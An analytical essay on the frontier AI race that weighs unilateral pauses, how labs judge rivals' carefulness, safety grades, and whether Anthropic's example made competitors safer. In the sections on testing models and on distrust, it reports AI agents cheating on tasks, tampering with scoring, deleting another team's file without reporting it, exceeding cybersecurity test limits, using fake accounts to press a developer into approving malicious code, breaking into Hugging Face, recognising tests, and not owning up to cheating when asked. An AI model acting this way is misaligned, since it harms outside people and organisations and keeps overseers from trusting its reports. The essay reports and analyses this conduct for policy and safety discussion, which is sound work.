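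Suppose Alder and Birch each put their own risk at 10% and the other's at 20%, and ε is 2 points. Each concludes that its presence lowers the total risk by 1 point. If both are in fact equally careful, neither lowers the risk by beating the other, and each adds 2 points. Neither lab would find this mistake by checking its arithmetic, because the error is in its opinion of its rival.

### If the careful labs stop alone

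SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alexander's definition, in which he attributes three demands to people who hold this view. A company that takes the danger seriously should stop building, even if it expects the race to continue without it. Its employees should quit, including those who work on safety. And a country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI development, even if it expects others to keep racing.

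Alexander thinks a global pause would be best and calls working for one Plan A. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the essay, Alexander expects that Plan A will probably fail and that a large share of the good outcomes would come through Plan C, which covers everything else. Plan C goes better if the leading companies believe AI is dangerous. If those companies stop alone, companies that worry less take the lead.

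Alexander has made a version of this argument since 2022, when he warned that a campaign to shame AI companies would most hurt the ones most capable of feeling shame. This is the strongest part of his case, because people who respond to a moral appeal to stop building AI are likely to be more careful than those who ignore it, so a partly successful appeal leaves a more careless group in the race.

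How much a lab raises the total risk by stopping depends on which labs remain. Suppose Alder and Cedar each have a 10% risk and Birch has a 20% risk, and each lab has an equal chance of leading. The average risk is 13.3%. If Alder stops and the other two split its chance of leading equally, the risk rises by 1.7 points to 15%. If Cedar then stops too, it rises by another 5 points to 20%. These figures leave out any benefit from a slower race. The argument for staying is therefore strongest for the last careful lab, and much weaker for a company that believes another leading company is about as careful as itself.

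At the national level, Alexander's argument depends on whether the other country is racing. *Against SURA* uses China as its example of a country that might continue after the United States stopped. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and recommends that the United States improve AI safety both on its own and with others. If that is right about China, the United States would lose less by holding back than Alexander fears.

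Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause is the best outcome and that people should prepare for its failure. But he thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He also points out that what is best for the world's overall efforts may not be best for one person or company. He accepts that extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C, but expects reasonable ones to help it on balance. He thinks people who quit major labs and raise the alarm obviously have an effect.

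Some people go further and want a whole frontier company to announce that it does not know how to make its technology safe, and then close. Governments would find it hard to ignore a company that gave up a fortune for this reason. Rivals that say they would slow down if others did would have less of an excuse not to. The company could also spend its remaining money on safety research and campaigning for an agreement.

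A shutdown might fail in several ways. Outsiders could think the business was failing and the company was using principle as an excuse, though that would be hard to believe of a company that investors value at more than a trillion dollars. The company's researchers might join its rivals and speed them up. Its safety team could no longer study the newest models unless another company gave it access.

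Suppose the risk would fall to 5% if all the labs paused. Ignoring the extra competition Alder causes by staying, the risk is 17% if Alder keeps racing and 20% if it closes and nobody follows. Closing is then the better choice if the chance that the others follow is above 20%. A chance that high seems a lot to expect from one company's sacrifice, but it is not absurd. If staying also added a percentage point of risk through competition, the threshold would fall to about 13%.

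*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of stopping alone. In Irving's version, the company would announce a pause in training its most capable models, and perhaps in smaller-scale capabilities research. It would move the affected staff to safety work and products instead of firing them. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else, and would invite other companies and countries to improve the definition later. If the others did not pause, it would resume training.

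If the others don't join, a conditional pause raises the risk much less than closing does. Suppose a failed pause reduces Alder's chance of leading from 30% to 20%, so that the risk is 18% when it resumes. Pausing is then better than continuing to race if there is more than about an 8% chance that the others join. A conditional pause also gives rivals a reason to join, because Alder will stay stopped only if they stop too, whereas a closed company has nothing left to offer them.

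Irving doubts that getting companies to promise a conditional pause ("we'll stop if you do") is always easier than persuading them to stop. A company that made this promise would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' conduct and on reasoning about their strategy, which companies seldom do. His own proposal has some of the same difficulty, because the company has to decide when the others have failed to follow and will have a commercial reason to decide early.

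The disagreement is narrower than the essays' titles suggest. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply to Vitalik, in which he ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most careful companies second. He accepts that those companies might fail to arrange one. Pace admires much of Alexander's work but finds his position on this issue deeply distasteful. The two sides differ mainly over what a careful company should do if it tries to get an agreement and fails. Alexander would still rather have the more careful company in front, while supporters of SURA would have it stop anyway.

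### The duty to change the circumstances

The formula treats the race as something a lab can join or leave but can't alter. Nate Soares objects to that assumption in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because one could do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility also takes on "an even greater responsibility" to do everything possible to change the circumstances.

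The illustrative numbers support him. Alder's presence in the race lowers the risk by at most 3 percentage points, while a pause by all the labs would lower it by 12, from 17% to 5%. If Alder could make such a pause 25 percentage points more likely while still racing, that would lower the risk by 3 points, as much as its presence in the race does at most. A lab that spent nearly all its effort on staying in front may therefore be neglecting its best opportunity to reduce the risk.

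Soares thinks Anthropic's leaders do too little. He cites a September 2026 television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned, and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. One evasive answer is limited evidence, but a lab that needs the public to understand the danger has a strong reason to answer that question plainly.

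Zarkesh judges Anthropic's efforts more kindly, saying the company has done an enormous amount to raise awareness of AI's risks and has worked with politicians on regulation. But Mowshowitz thinks a draft AI bill that leaked from the company was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

Caring who wins can also make a lab worse at changing the circumstances. Zarkesh worries that Anthropic has an institutional incentive to think badly of its competitors, because a higher opinion of them would make its acceleration harder to justify. If Alder revised its estimate of Birch's risk from 20% to 13%, the most it could lower the total risk by racing would fall from 3 percentage points to 0.9. People who have given years to Alder would find that revision unpleasant. But they need some trust in Birch to negotiate a slowdown, since any agreement will leave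 some things to judgement. Zarkesh found it hard to recognise this bias while working among intelligent, well-meaning people who shared it.

### George and the weapons laboratory

A lab might correctly conclude that staying at the frontier lowers the total risk and still wonder whether it is right to build frontier AI. Alexander lists the belief that racing is "deontologically evil" (wrong in itself, whatever its consequences) among the assumptions that could justify SURA. Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist but is inclined to agree with this belief.

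The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973, in a critique of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. George is a young chemist with poor health and small children, and he can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a chemist without such scruples who will pursue the research more eagerly.

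Utilitarians would generally tell George to take the job, and would think the answer obvious. Williams thought they were wrong. He thought people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, which differs from their responsibility for what they fail to prevent others from doing. If George has to abandon his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans change the balance of consequences, his actions are hardly his own.

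The example makes a good case that George may refuse. By the same reasoning, an engineer who turns down a job at a frontier lab is not simply confused, even if somebody less careful takes it. But the example doesn't show that consequences never outweigh a person's commitments. In a companion example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth himself. Williams was inclined to think that Jim should do it, though he denied that the choice was easy. The stakes with AI could be far higher. If Alder's presence really reduced the chance of human extinction by 3 percentage points, it would save about 240 million lives on average in a world of 8 billion people, and its founders would find it hard to justify staying out just to keep their hands clean.

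Williams also took as given the kinds of facts that people dispute about AI. George's colleague knows who would take the job, how that person would behave, and that the laboratory will exist regardless. In the formula's terms, George can be sure that he replaces someone worse and that ε is zero. The example therefore can't show whether a real lab does more good than harm.

George's case also fits employees better than founders. George would fill a vacancy, whereas the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic created new laboratories. The comparison would be closer if George opened a second weapons laboratory because he distrusted the people running the first. His colleague could then no longer tell him that the new laboratory would exist without him.

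A careful lab also can't do good in the way George could. George would help by working without enthusiasm, which would slow the weapons research. A frontier lab that works slowly loses its lead and its chance of replacing someone worse. It has to be nearly as zealous as the rival it fears, and that zeal contributes to ε.

Carlsmith's move to Anthropic is closer to George's situation, since the company would have existed without him. Carlsmith (2025) writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he left a grant-making organisation, where he had studied the dangers of powerful AI since 2019, to help design Claude's character and the constitution that describes it. SURA would ask him to quit too, since it makes no exception for safety staff. But the colleague's argument doesn't apply to him, because a more zealous candidate for that job might have been welcome. Whether his work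 lowers the risk depends on how much safer he makes Claude, and on whether a safer Claude also helps Anthropic to race.

George could only take the job or leave it. A company with billions of dollars and access to governments can also lobby for rules that would bind it, offer its rivals a conditional pause, and tell the public plainly how dangerous it thinks its work is. If it does none of these things, it can't fairly compare its position to George's.

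## How can a lab tell whether its rivals are less careful?

If a lab cares who wins because it fears a catastrophe, it has to compare its own risk of causing one with its rival's. If the risks are equal, that fear gives it no extra reason to want to win. A lab can be right about how dangerous AI is and still be wrong about which lab is more likely to cause a disaster.

If two labs each think a catastrophe is more likely with the other in front, at least one of them is wrong, and both are wrong if they are equally careful, unless they have different dangers in mind. Musk feared that DeepMind would concentrate power, and somebody at DeepMind could have feared that a hurried newcomer would make a careless mistake. Both fears might have been correct, but neither would have been enough to tell whose victory was safer overall.

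These mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose Alder and Birch each count a disaster as a loss of 600, and each puts its own risk at 10% and the other's at 20%. Each then expects to lose 60 more if the other wins. In the contest that somebody is sure to win, with a prize of 100, a fear of that size raised each lab's spending from 25 to 40 and left their odds of winning even. If both labs' risk is really 10%, the extra spending doesn't make a disaster any less likely.

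| Who distrusts the other | Total spending | Chance of disaster if both labs' risk is 10% | Chance of disaster if Alder's is 10% and Birch's is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 10% | 15% |
| Only Alder | 62 | 10% | 13.8% |
| Both | 80 | 10% | 15% |

In the last column, Alder is right about Birch. But if Birch distrusts Alder just as much, the chance of disaster is 15%, the same as if neither lab cared who won. Alder's correct judgement reduces the risk only when Birch doesn't distrust Alder as much, and then only by about one percentage point. These figures leave out any harm from haste, and in the enmity models mutual suspicion also makes both labs cut corners.

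### Grades for companies

The broadest comparison of AI companies is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 2.0 for a C, and averaged them.

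| Company | Average | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | F | D |

Anthropic came first, but it leads OpenAI by only about one step on the scale, the distance from a C+ to a B−. The largest difference is in governance, which covers company structure and whistleblower protection. The two domains that bear most directly on catastrophe are risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, and existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very powerful AI under control. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same letter grade in both, though OpenAI scored slightly higher in risk assessment. So the Index gives Anthropic little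 reason to think OpenAI's victory would be more catastrophic than its own, but much more reason to worry about xAI.

The experts based their grades on documents and reported practices. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true, and that it often can't tell a lack of openness from poor safety work. For instance, it couldn't assess how much companies spend to protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. A secretive but careful lab would therefore get a worse grade than it deserved.

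The experts also thought that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally as their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some cited what competitors might do. If a company drops such a promise because it distrusts its rivals, they have a new reason to distrust it.

### Tests of models

Another way to compare labs is to test what they build. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method, which uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces and other environments and runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, assigned to free space in shared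 file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

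On this test, Anthropic's best model cheated about five times as often as OpenAI's. But the cheating rates of two Google models differed by almost 55 percentage points, so one model's score is a poor guide to how careful its maker is.

Other tests put the two labs in the opposite order. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted how often models broke the rules while searching for a hidden piece of data in a computer network. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, three OpenAI models broke the rules in 11.4% to 14.1% of 475 runs each, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. If the runs were independent, chance could easily explain the gap between Claude and the best of the OpenAI models, though probably not the gap with the worst. These were older models doing a different kind of task, so the results don't contradict Gray Swan's, but they show that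 a lab can usually find a test on which its rival looks worse.

Newer models also do not always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt.

Anthropic has had serious failures of its own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test in nine of AISI's 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both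 found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested.

Newer models did better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised the test. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, told Axios that models' awareness of being tested was now "just a daily fact" of working with them. If one lab's models are better at spotting tests, they could get better scores without being any safer.

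A lab can't rely on models to report their own cheating. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited, they did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

### From small failures to catastrophe

Rates of cheating are a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe because they don't measure how much harm a failure would do. A model that often takes harmless shortcuts could be less dangerous than one that rarely cheats but hides a serious attack when it does.

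Tests of misuse measure the danger more directly. Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The rate is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon, so OpenAI's safeguards look more than twice as good. But a determined attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt were independent, they would have an even chance of success after about 24 attempts on OpenAI's model and 11 on Google's. Whether that difference prevents a disaster depends on whether the company notices and stops the attacker first, and whether the model's answer would help the attacker.

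A lab would learn very little about how careful its rivals are even from a complete record of disasters. Suppose Alder thinks it equally likely that Birch's risk of catastrophe is 10% or 20%. Birch then wins the race and nothing goes wrong. Alder should raise its confidence that Birch's risk was 10% only from 50% to 53%, because a lab with a 20% risk avoids disaster four times out of five. Evidence about rare events has to come mostly from near misses and inspections of how a lab works.

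METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does some of this inspection. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

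Reviewers of Anthropic's report called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

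If the risk is low because the models are not yet very capable, a clean record so far doesn't prove that a lab is careful. A careless lab with equally limited models could have the same record.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about AI that automates research. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the danger was very low. In November, with much more access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

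These reviews describe one lab, so they can't show whether Anthropic is more or less careful than OpenAI. A lab that gives critics access will also collect more published criticism than one that doesn't. A fairer comparison requires putting the same questions to several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot of this kind, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. It looked at the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would escape their control, which is closer to the catastrophe that safety-motivated labs fear than anything measured by published cheating scores.

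### A reason to keep distrusting

When the evidence is this weak, a lab can easily believe what suits it. Zarkesh therefore worries, in the letter dated 26 November 2026 and updated on 1 December, that a company which justifies leading by its distrust of rivals has a reason to keep distrusting them. This worry applies especially to Anthropic's opinion of Altman and OpenAI.

People who think of themselves as altruists are very uncomfortable considering that their work might be harmful, and Zarkesh describes feeling this about work that had been a source of pride. The discomfort grew as Anthropic's competitors came to share many of its concerns. Someone who fears disaster would normally welcome good news about a rival, but for these employees it also threatened their reason for being at Anthropic.

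Zarkesh recalls describing Anthropic's culture as a hive mind while working there, without realising that distrust might be turning the company's most important potential partners into enemies. The letter also accepts that Anthropic has historical reasons to distrust OpenAI. It criticises the company for being slow to revise that distrust, which could be out of date even if it was reasonable at first.

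This is one former employee's interpretation of colleagues' motives. Zarkesh lost confidence in Anthropic before leaving, then talked to hundreds of people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. Anthropic's staff may lack the information Zarkesh got from those conversations, but employees of rival labs also have reasons to make their employers sound trustworthy.

Coxon, who had done research at both labs over three years, told Axios that it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", and that this can help justify pushing ahead. According to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026), he said that both labs were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety. If he is right, each lab is correct that the other is racing, but neither can use this to show that it is more careful.

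Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of its shares, so he probably had no financial motive for criticising it, though he still owns part of OpenAI. He also qualifies this testimony with "sometimes" and "maybe", which makes it weaker than his warnings about AI itself.

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before Coxon's resignation became public, also doubts that the labs differ as much as their records suggest. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton writes that it is "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic hasn't had an equally severe incident. He says competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety. Benton was about to join METR, so he has a professional interest in outside scrutiny,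 but he had seen Anthropic's safety work from inside.

Neither company immediately answered Huamani's request for comment on Coxon's claims, but two current Anthropic employees agreed with Coxon in replies to his post. One, Evan Hubinger, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). His estimate supports Coxon's view of the danger but doesn't show whether Anthropic judges OpenAI fairly.

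Amodei answered a similar critic, Nathan Calvin, a month before Zarkesh's letter. In the reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei admits some mistakes but argues that Anthropic's costly safety measures far outweigh them. His examples include strong safeguards against biological weapons and support for state regulation when it was politically dangerous. He also repeats his case for the race to the top. The safety measures are reasons to think that Anthropic is careful, but they are not evidence that OpenAI is less careful. The case for a race to the top would apply even if both labs were equally careful.

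One item on Calvin's list shows how a company can judge itself leniently. After Claude broke into outsiders' systems during tests, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from this claim, and Amodei agrees it could have handled the matter better. Any company writing to Congress would be tempted to choose the more favorable explanation, so the letter is only modest evidence of self-deception. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had explained OpenAI's incidents less favorably when the facts were similar.

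Labs can also end up too distrustful even when nobody reasons badly. Suppose ten people consider starting a lab to compete with Birch, whose true risk is 15%. Their estimates of that risk are honest and correct on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The most pessimistic of the ten will, on average, put the risk at about 23%. If only that person starts a lab, its founder will sincerely believe an estimate that is about 8 points too high. The founder will then hire people who find that estimate convincing, and their agreement will seem to confirm it.

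A founder can correct for this by giving weight to informed people who saw the same evidence and stayed at Birch. Those people are biased too, since they would have to think badly of themselves if the founder were right. People who leave may know something that outsiders don't, as Brockman and Sutskever did after bargaining with Musk. But a lab shouldn't count its employees' shared distrust as a thousand separate observations.

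### Evidence that should change a lab's mind

The best evidence about whether Birch is careful is an action it would take if it were careful but probably wouldn't take if it were careless. Statements are weak evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has called racing towards self-improving AI risky and favours both voluntary slowing and binding rules. A careful rival would say this, but a careless one might also say it to improve its reputation.

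Better evidence is OpenAI's recent decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Labs guard these figures closely because they reveal progress. Zarkesh calls the disclosure an act of good faith because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He concedes, though, that OpenAI may expect to benefit if the industry adopts this measure for controlling the pace of development.

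Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 20% chance that OpenAI is as careful as Anthropic is. If a careful OpenAI would be twice as likely as a careless one to publish the figures, Anthropic should raise its estimate to 33% when OpenAI publishes them. If competitive reasons would make both equally likely to publish, the estimate should stay at 20%. A single disclosure can't justify full trust, but several that a careless lab would be reluctant to make could raise the estimate quickly.

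Inspections in which METR had the same access to both labs would provide stronger evidence. If METR found that OpenAI monitored its agents as closely as Anthropic did, Anthropic should think better of its rival. If it found that OpenAI's monitoring was much worse, Anthropic would have better grounds for distrust than it has now. Benton also wants companies to meet stricter requirements for reporting incidents and near misses. Those reports would need to include how much each company uses its agents and how hard it looks for problems, because otherwise the most thorough lab could appear the most dangerous.

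A lab should also revise its estimate of its own risk. The Mythos 5 incident and METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring are reasons for Anthropic to raise that estimate, which would narrow the gap it sees between itself and OpenAI as much as good news about OpenAI would. To judge both companies by the same standard, Anthropic could ask reviewers to assess incident descriptions with the companies' names removed. If the same conduct looked worse once the reviewers knew it was OpenAI's, part of the distrust would come from the name.

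The lab could also write down in advance what a rival would have to do to earn more trust, such as delaying a profitable model over a safety problem or giving evaluators access that the rival couldn't revoke. If the rival did those things and the lab found new objections, Zarkesh's explanation would become much more convincing. If nobody at the lab could name anything that would change their minds, they shouldn't use their distrust as an estimate of risk.

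## Has a safety-motivated leader made its rivals safer or only faster?

A lab that thinks its rivals are careless can try both to beat them and to make them more careful. Amodei says that Anthropic aimed from the start to reduce the risk from everybody's models as well as its own.

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei explains how the race to the top should make rivals safer. Anthropic publishes methods for others to copy. It also attracts talented people by behaving responsibly, so its competitors have to match its behaviour to hire them. Its detailed analyses of its models' risks also help the public scrutinise the industry.

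Amodei is most specific about hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because they admired a particular practice. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

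Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread this way, so outsiders can't check the claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much candidates care about it.

Amodei denies that the race to the top is a plan to build safe AI first. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the field, so Anthropic could be making its rivals both safer and faster.

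### What a good example is worth

In the earlier arithmetic about staying at the frontier, Alder could reduce the total risk only by leading in Birch's place. Suppose its example also lowers Birch's own risk of causing a catastrophe by an amount t. That helps whenever Birch leads, so Alder's presence reduces the total risk by

δ(p_r − p_o) + (1 − δ)t − ε.

As before, δ is Alder's chance of leading, p_r and p_o are the risks if Birch leads and if Alder leads, and ε is the risk added by the extra competition. With δ at 0.3, p_r at 20% and p_o at 10%, Alder did more good than harm only if ε was below 3 percentage points. That limit rises to 4.4 points if Alder's example lowers Birch's risk by 2 points, and to 6.5 points if it lowers Birch's risk by 5.

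A lab with no chance of leading could still do good in this way, because the example would then be worth all of t. The race to the top is therefore mainly an argument for having influence, and it supports trying to lead only to the extent that leading adds to it.

A leader that sets a good example should also make the race less intense, because a lab that cares who wins should become less determined to win as its rivals adopt safer practices. In the earlier case of mutual distrust, Alder and Birch each put the other's risk 10 points above its own, feared a loss of 60 and spent 40. If each then sees the other adopt better practices and halves its estimate of the gap, the feared loss drops to 30 and each spends 32.5.

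### Methods and policies

For example, Anthropic gave away its work on interpretability, which means looking inside a model to find out why it behaves as it does. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an early 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said this research had no commercial value for about four years, but Anthropic funded it and published all of it.

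Anthropic's rivals have used similar interpretability methods. In October 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic published studies that used sparse autoencoders to pick out individual concepts inside its models. OpenAI published a similar study of GPT-4 in June 2024, and Google DeepMind released a set of sparse autoencoders for its own models in July. But another group of researchers had described much the same technique a few weeks before Anthropic's first study. Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder whom Amodei credits with founding the field of interpretability, had also worked on it at Google and OpenAI before Anthropic existed. Anthropic probably sped up the spread of the method, but other labs would probably have found it without Anthropic.

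Amodei's main example of rivals following Anthropic's lead is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy of September 2023. The policy set levels of danger, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for germs, and required stricter safeguards at each level. At the third level, a model could help an unskilled person do things with biological weapons that would otherwise take a doctorate in virology. Amodei said this could increase the number of people capable of such harm from tens of thousands to tens of millions. Anthropic would then have to stop the model from giving such help and protect it better against theft.

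OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both also tie safeguards to tests for dangerous capabilities. According to CFR's transcript, Amodei said that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. That is fair for OpenAI, but DeepMind took eight months. He added that Anthropic sometimes follows the others.

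The dates fit his claim, but the labs may have been drawing on the same ideas more than on one another. In May 2023, four months before Anthropic's policy, researchers led by a DeepMind team, with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities and using the results to decide whether to train or release them. METR, then called ARC Evals, was also developing the idea of a scaling policy, and Anthropic thanked it for its help.

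Governments were pressing them too. Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI announced in late October that it was writing such a policy. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. DeepMind had published its framework four days before the summit opened.

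If OpenAI would otherwise have waited for the Seoul deadline, Anthropic's example brought OpenAI's policy forward by about 14 months. That is probably an upper limit, because OpenAI had its own reasons to write a policy. But the governments at Seoul could point to existing policies, so Anthropic's example may also have helped bring about the deadline.

Later policies are weaker evidence of copying. Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, so a company that publishes one may simply be obeying the law. Anthropic supported the law and can claim some credit for it, but a company doesn't need the best model to lobby for a bill.

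A rival that adopts a similar safety policy hasn't necessarily become safer. Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety policies, but the *AI Safety Index* gave both a D+ for existential safety. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's practices are still woefully inadequate, in which case a rival that copied all of them would be inadequate too. Rivals can also follow Anthropic when it weakens its commitments. It has dropped its promise to pause even if others didn't, and critics say it was the first company to supplement its main policy with a second, weaker framework.

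### Evaluators inside the labs

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's past evaluations, starting with a March 2023 report on both GPT-4 and Claude. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of unreleased models since GPT-4. Outside testing therefore didn't start at Anthropic and spread to OpenAI. The four companies in METR's early 2026 pilot also let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning.

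Anthropic did go further that year. It let a METR employee spend three weeks attacking its systems for monitoring AI agents, which exposed several new weaknesses. In September, in his first essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access". Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September, the weekend of Amodei's announcement.

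Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also mentions pressure from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and from public worry about catastrophe. But people had known about the attack for about six weeks before Altman made his promise, and he made it only when Amodei did. Anthropic's announcement therefore probably determined the timing, though it might have had little effect without the attack.

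Evaluators were also asking for better access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo and others had been making the general argument for some time.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page agreement calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and leaves the companies to police themselves. President Trump called it "morally binding".

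Anthropic let its evaluators in first. Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, cites both the company's September commitment and the Accord. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

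Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented these agreements as fulfilling the Accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. He thinks OpenAI chose credible partners but didn't meet the promise. Apollo gets six people inside OpenAI for four months, and METR's first assessment covers a single large training run. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, which looks to Mowshowitz like contract work. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its pilot will last six weeks.

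Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Anthropic's example seems to have affected what OpenAI promised more than what it did. If OpenAI had felt strong pressure to match Anthropic, it would probably have offered similar access. Its terms are closer to what one would expect from a company meeting a vague government agreement. It is too early to say whether the evaluators have made OpenAI's models safer.

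Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that voluntary access can work at all. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also suspects that evaluators who depend on a lab for their pay, or hope to work there, will go easy on it. METR reduces the pay problem by refusing money from the companies, although it accepts free access to their models. Joe Benton moved in the other direction, from Anthropic to METR, but one case is weak evidence. Karpf's main point holds because a lab that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also make them leave.

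### Nine costly choices and nine complaints

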